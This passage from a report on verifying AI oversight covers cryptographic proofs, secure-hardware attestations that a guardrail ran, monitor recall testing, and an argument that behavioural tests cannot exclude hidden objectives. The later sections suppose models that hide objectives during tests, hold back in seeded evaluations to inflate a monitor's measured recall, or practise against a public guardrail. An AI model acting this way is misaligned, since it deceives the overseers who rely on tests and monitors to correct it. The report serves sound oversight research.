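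The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the calculation the cheating affects. The paper estimates that checking 5% of the blocks would catch a company that had skipped a quarter of the training steps 87% of the time. But in one configuration, a company that changed 10% of the model's parameters (its weights) could affect so few blocks that checking half of all blocks would catch it only 50% of the time. At a common low numerical precision, some deliberate changes to a model's answers were no larger than ordinary rounding differences, so the paper recommends higher precision for checking a model in use.

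Zero-knowledge proofs have become faster. Jin, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters. In October 2026, Liang, Guo and colleagues reported in *zkLLMPoT* that a proof for a model of that size with 512 tokens of text took 131 seconds, though this covers only the mathematical operations in their benchmarks. An assessor could check the proof in under half a second.

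Lim and Yong handled models of up to 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the calculation. If a single part other than the first or last were false, the sample would have a 1.9% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits. Their prototype doesn't hide information the way a zero-knowledge proof does. It also proves statements about a simplified version of the model, which chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time in one test. A proof about a simplified monitor might therefore show a different verdict from the one given by the monitor the company used.

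*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to proving a fact about oversight. The researchers ran an agent inside a secure processor together with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and answers. Users of a demonstration Telegram bot could ask for an attestation that the guardrail had run. The researchers simulated 210 attempts to alter the guardrail, the attestation or the answer, and verification detected all of them.

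| System | Source | What it can prove | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Schnabl and colleagues | a model's score on a test | 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a GPU |
| AFTUNE | Jin and colleagues | sampled parts of training or use | 14 billion | 11–28% more training time at this size |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Jin and colleagues | that a stated guardrail ran | 8 billion (the guardrail) | 34% more delay on average; 18.5 times the server price |
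| zkLLMPoT | Liang and colleagues | stated properties of a trained model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Lim and Yong | sampled parts of one calculation | 70 billion | 21 minutes to prove 5 of 163 parts |

All five are prototypes, and none tested a frontier developer's monitoring of its own agents. The components are more mature. Phones use secure processors to protect fingerprint data and encryption keys, and cloud companies rent such processors to customers. A developer could start committing to its logs now, because hashing them needs neither a secure processor nor a zero-knowledge proof. Proving what a large monitor did with those logs is much harder. OpenAI's coding monitor in March was one of the company's most powerful models, and probably much larger than most of the models in the table.

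### Proof that a monitor ran is not proof that it works

An attestation can be valid even if the monitor missed an obvious attack. The Telegram project's experiments used Llama Guard 3 as the safety guardrail. It had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content, and a valid proof could have accompanied every miss. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

The attestation showed only that the secure processor ran the program that called Llama Guard. The model itself was on another company's servers, so users had to trust that company to run the right model. Developers should therefore state in their attestations whether the monitor's model was inside the secure processor or somewhere else.

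The method also requires the guardrail's code to be public, so that anyone can check its fingerprint. This would let an agent or attacker practise against it. A developer could avoid the problem by having an assessor inspect a private monitor and publish only its fingerprint. Later attestations would show that the company was still using the version the assessor had approved.

Secure hardware could also support a claim about recall. Suppose an assessor writes 300 seeded tests and commits to them before the developer chooses which version of its monitor to submit. A secure processor runs the monitor on the tests and attests that it flagged 240. The public then has strong evidence for a score of 80%, without seeing the monitor or the tests. If each test were 20,000 tokens long, this would cost about $350 at the rate in *Attestable Audits*, though one machine would need 38 days. But readers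 would still have to trust the assessor's judgement that the tests resembled real misbehaviour, because no cryptographic method can establish that they did.

### Whether behavioural tests can support safety claims

A May 2026 paper argues that no amount of ordinary testing can support some of the most important safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reason as follows:

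1. Laws and policies increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control.
2. Most of the available evidence comes from behavioural tests, which observe only what the model does.
3. A model that hides an objective during tests produces the same results as a model without one.
4. Behavioural tests therefore can't verify that the objective is absent.

The first premise is the weakest, because "demands" is too strong a word, at least for California's act. The act makes large developers describe how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight, but they can comply without proving that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that satisfying a law is different from verifying the safety claim behind it. They also acknowledge that their ratings of the laws depend partly on judgement, and that they checked only four of the 21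 laws and policies, including California's act, against the original texts.

The third premise is true of a model that hides its objective perfectly. If a model revealed its objective in one test out of 100, 300 independent tests would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence against a hidden objective, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the model can recognise tests and control what it reveals, which is uncertain. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if evaluators began routinely finding hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

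Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes of this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, with a false positive rate of 1%. But researchers can score a probe only on deception they already know about, so it might miss an unfamiliar kind. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it risks replacing one weak form of evidence with another. They would therefore combine probes with two other checks: disabling parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after safety training. An assessor would repeat all three inside secure hardware and publish the outcome even if the checks failed. Seth and Sankarapu think some of this is already practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest.

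Seth and Sankarapu's argument weakens claims about oversight less than claims about a model's aims. A developer can show that its monitor flags 80% of seeded attacks without knowing the model's aims, and they agree that AI control addresses a different question from theirs. But the problem in their third premise also applies when a developer claims that its monitor would catch a capable system trying to evade it. If the model held back during the seeded tests, the monitor's measured recall would be inflated, and a commitment and an attestation would not correct it.
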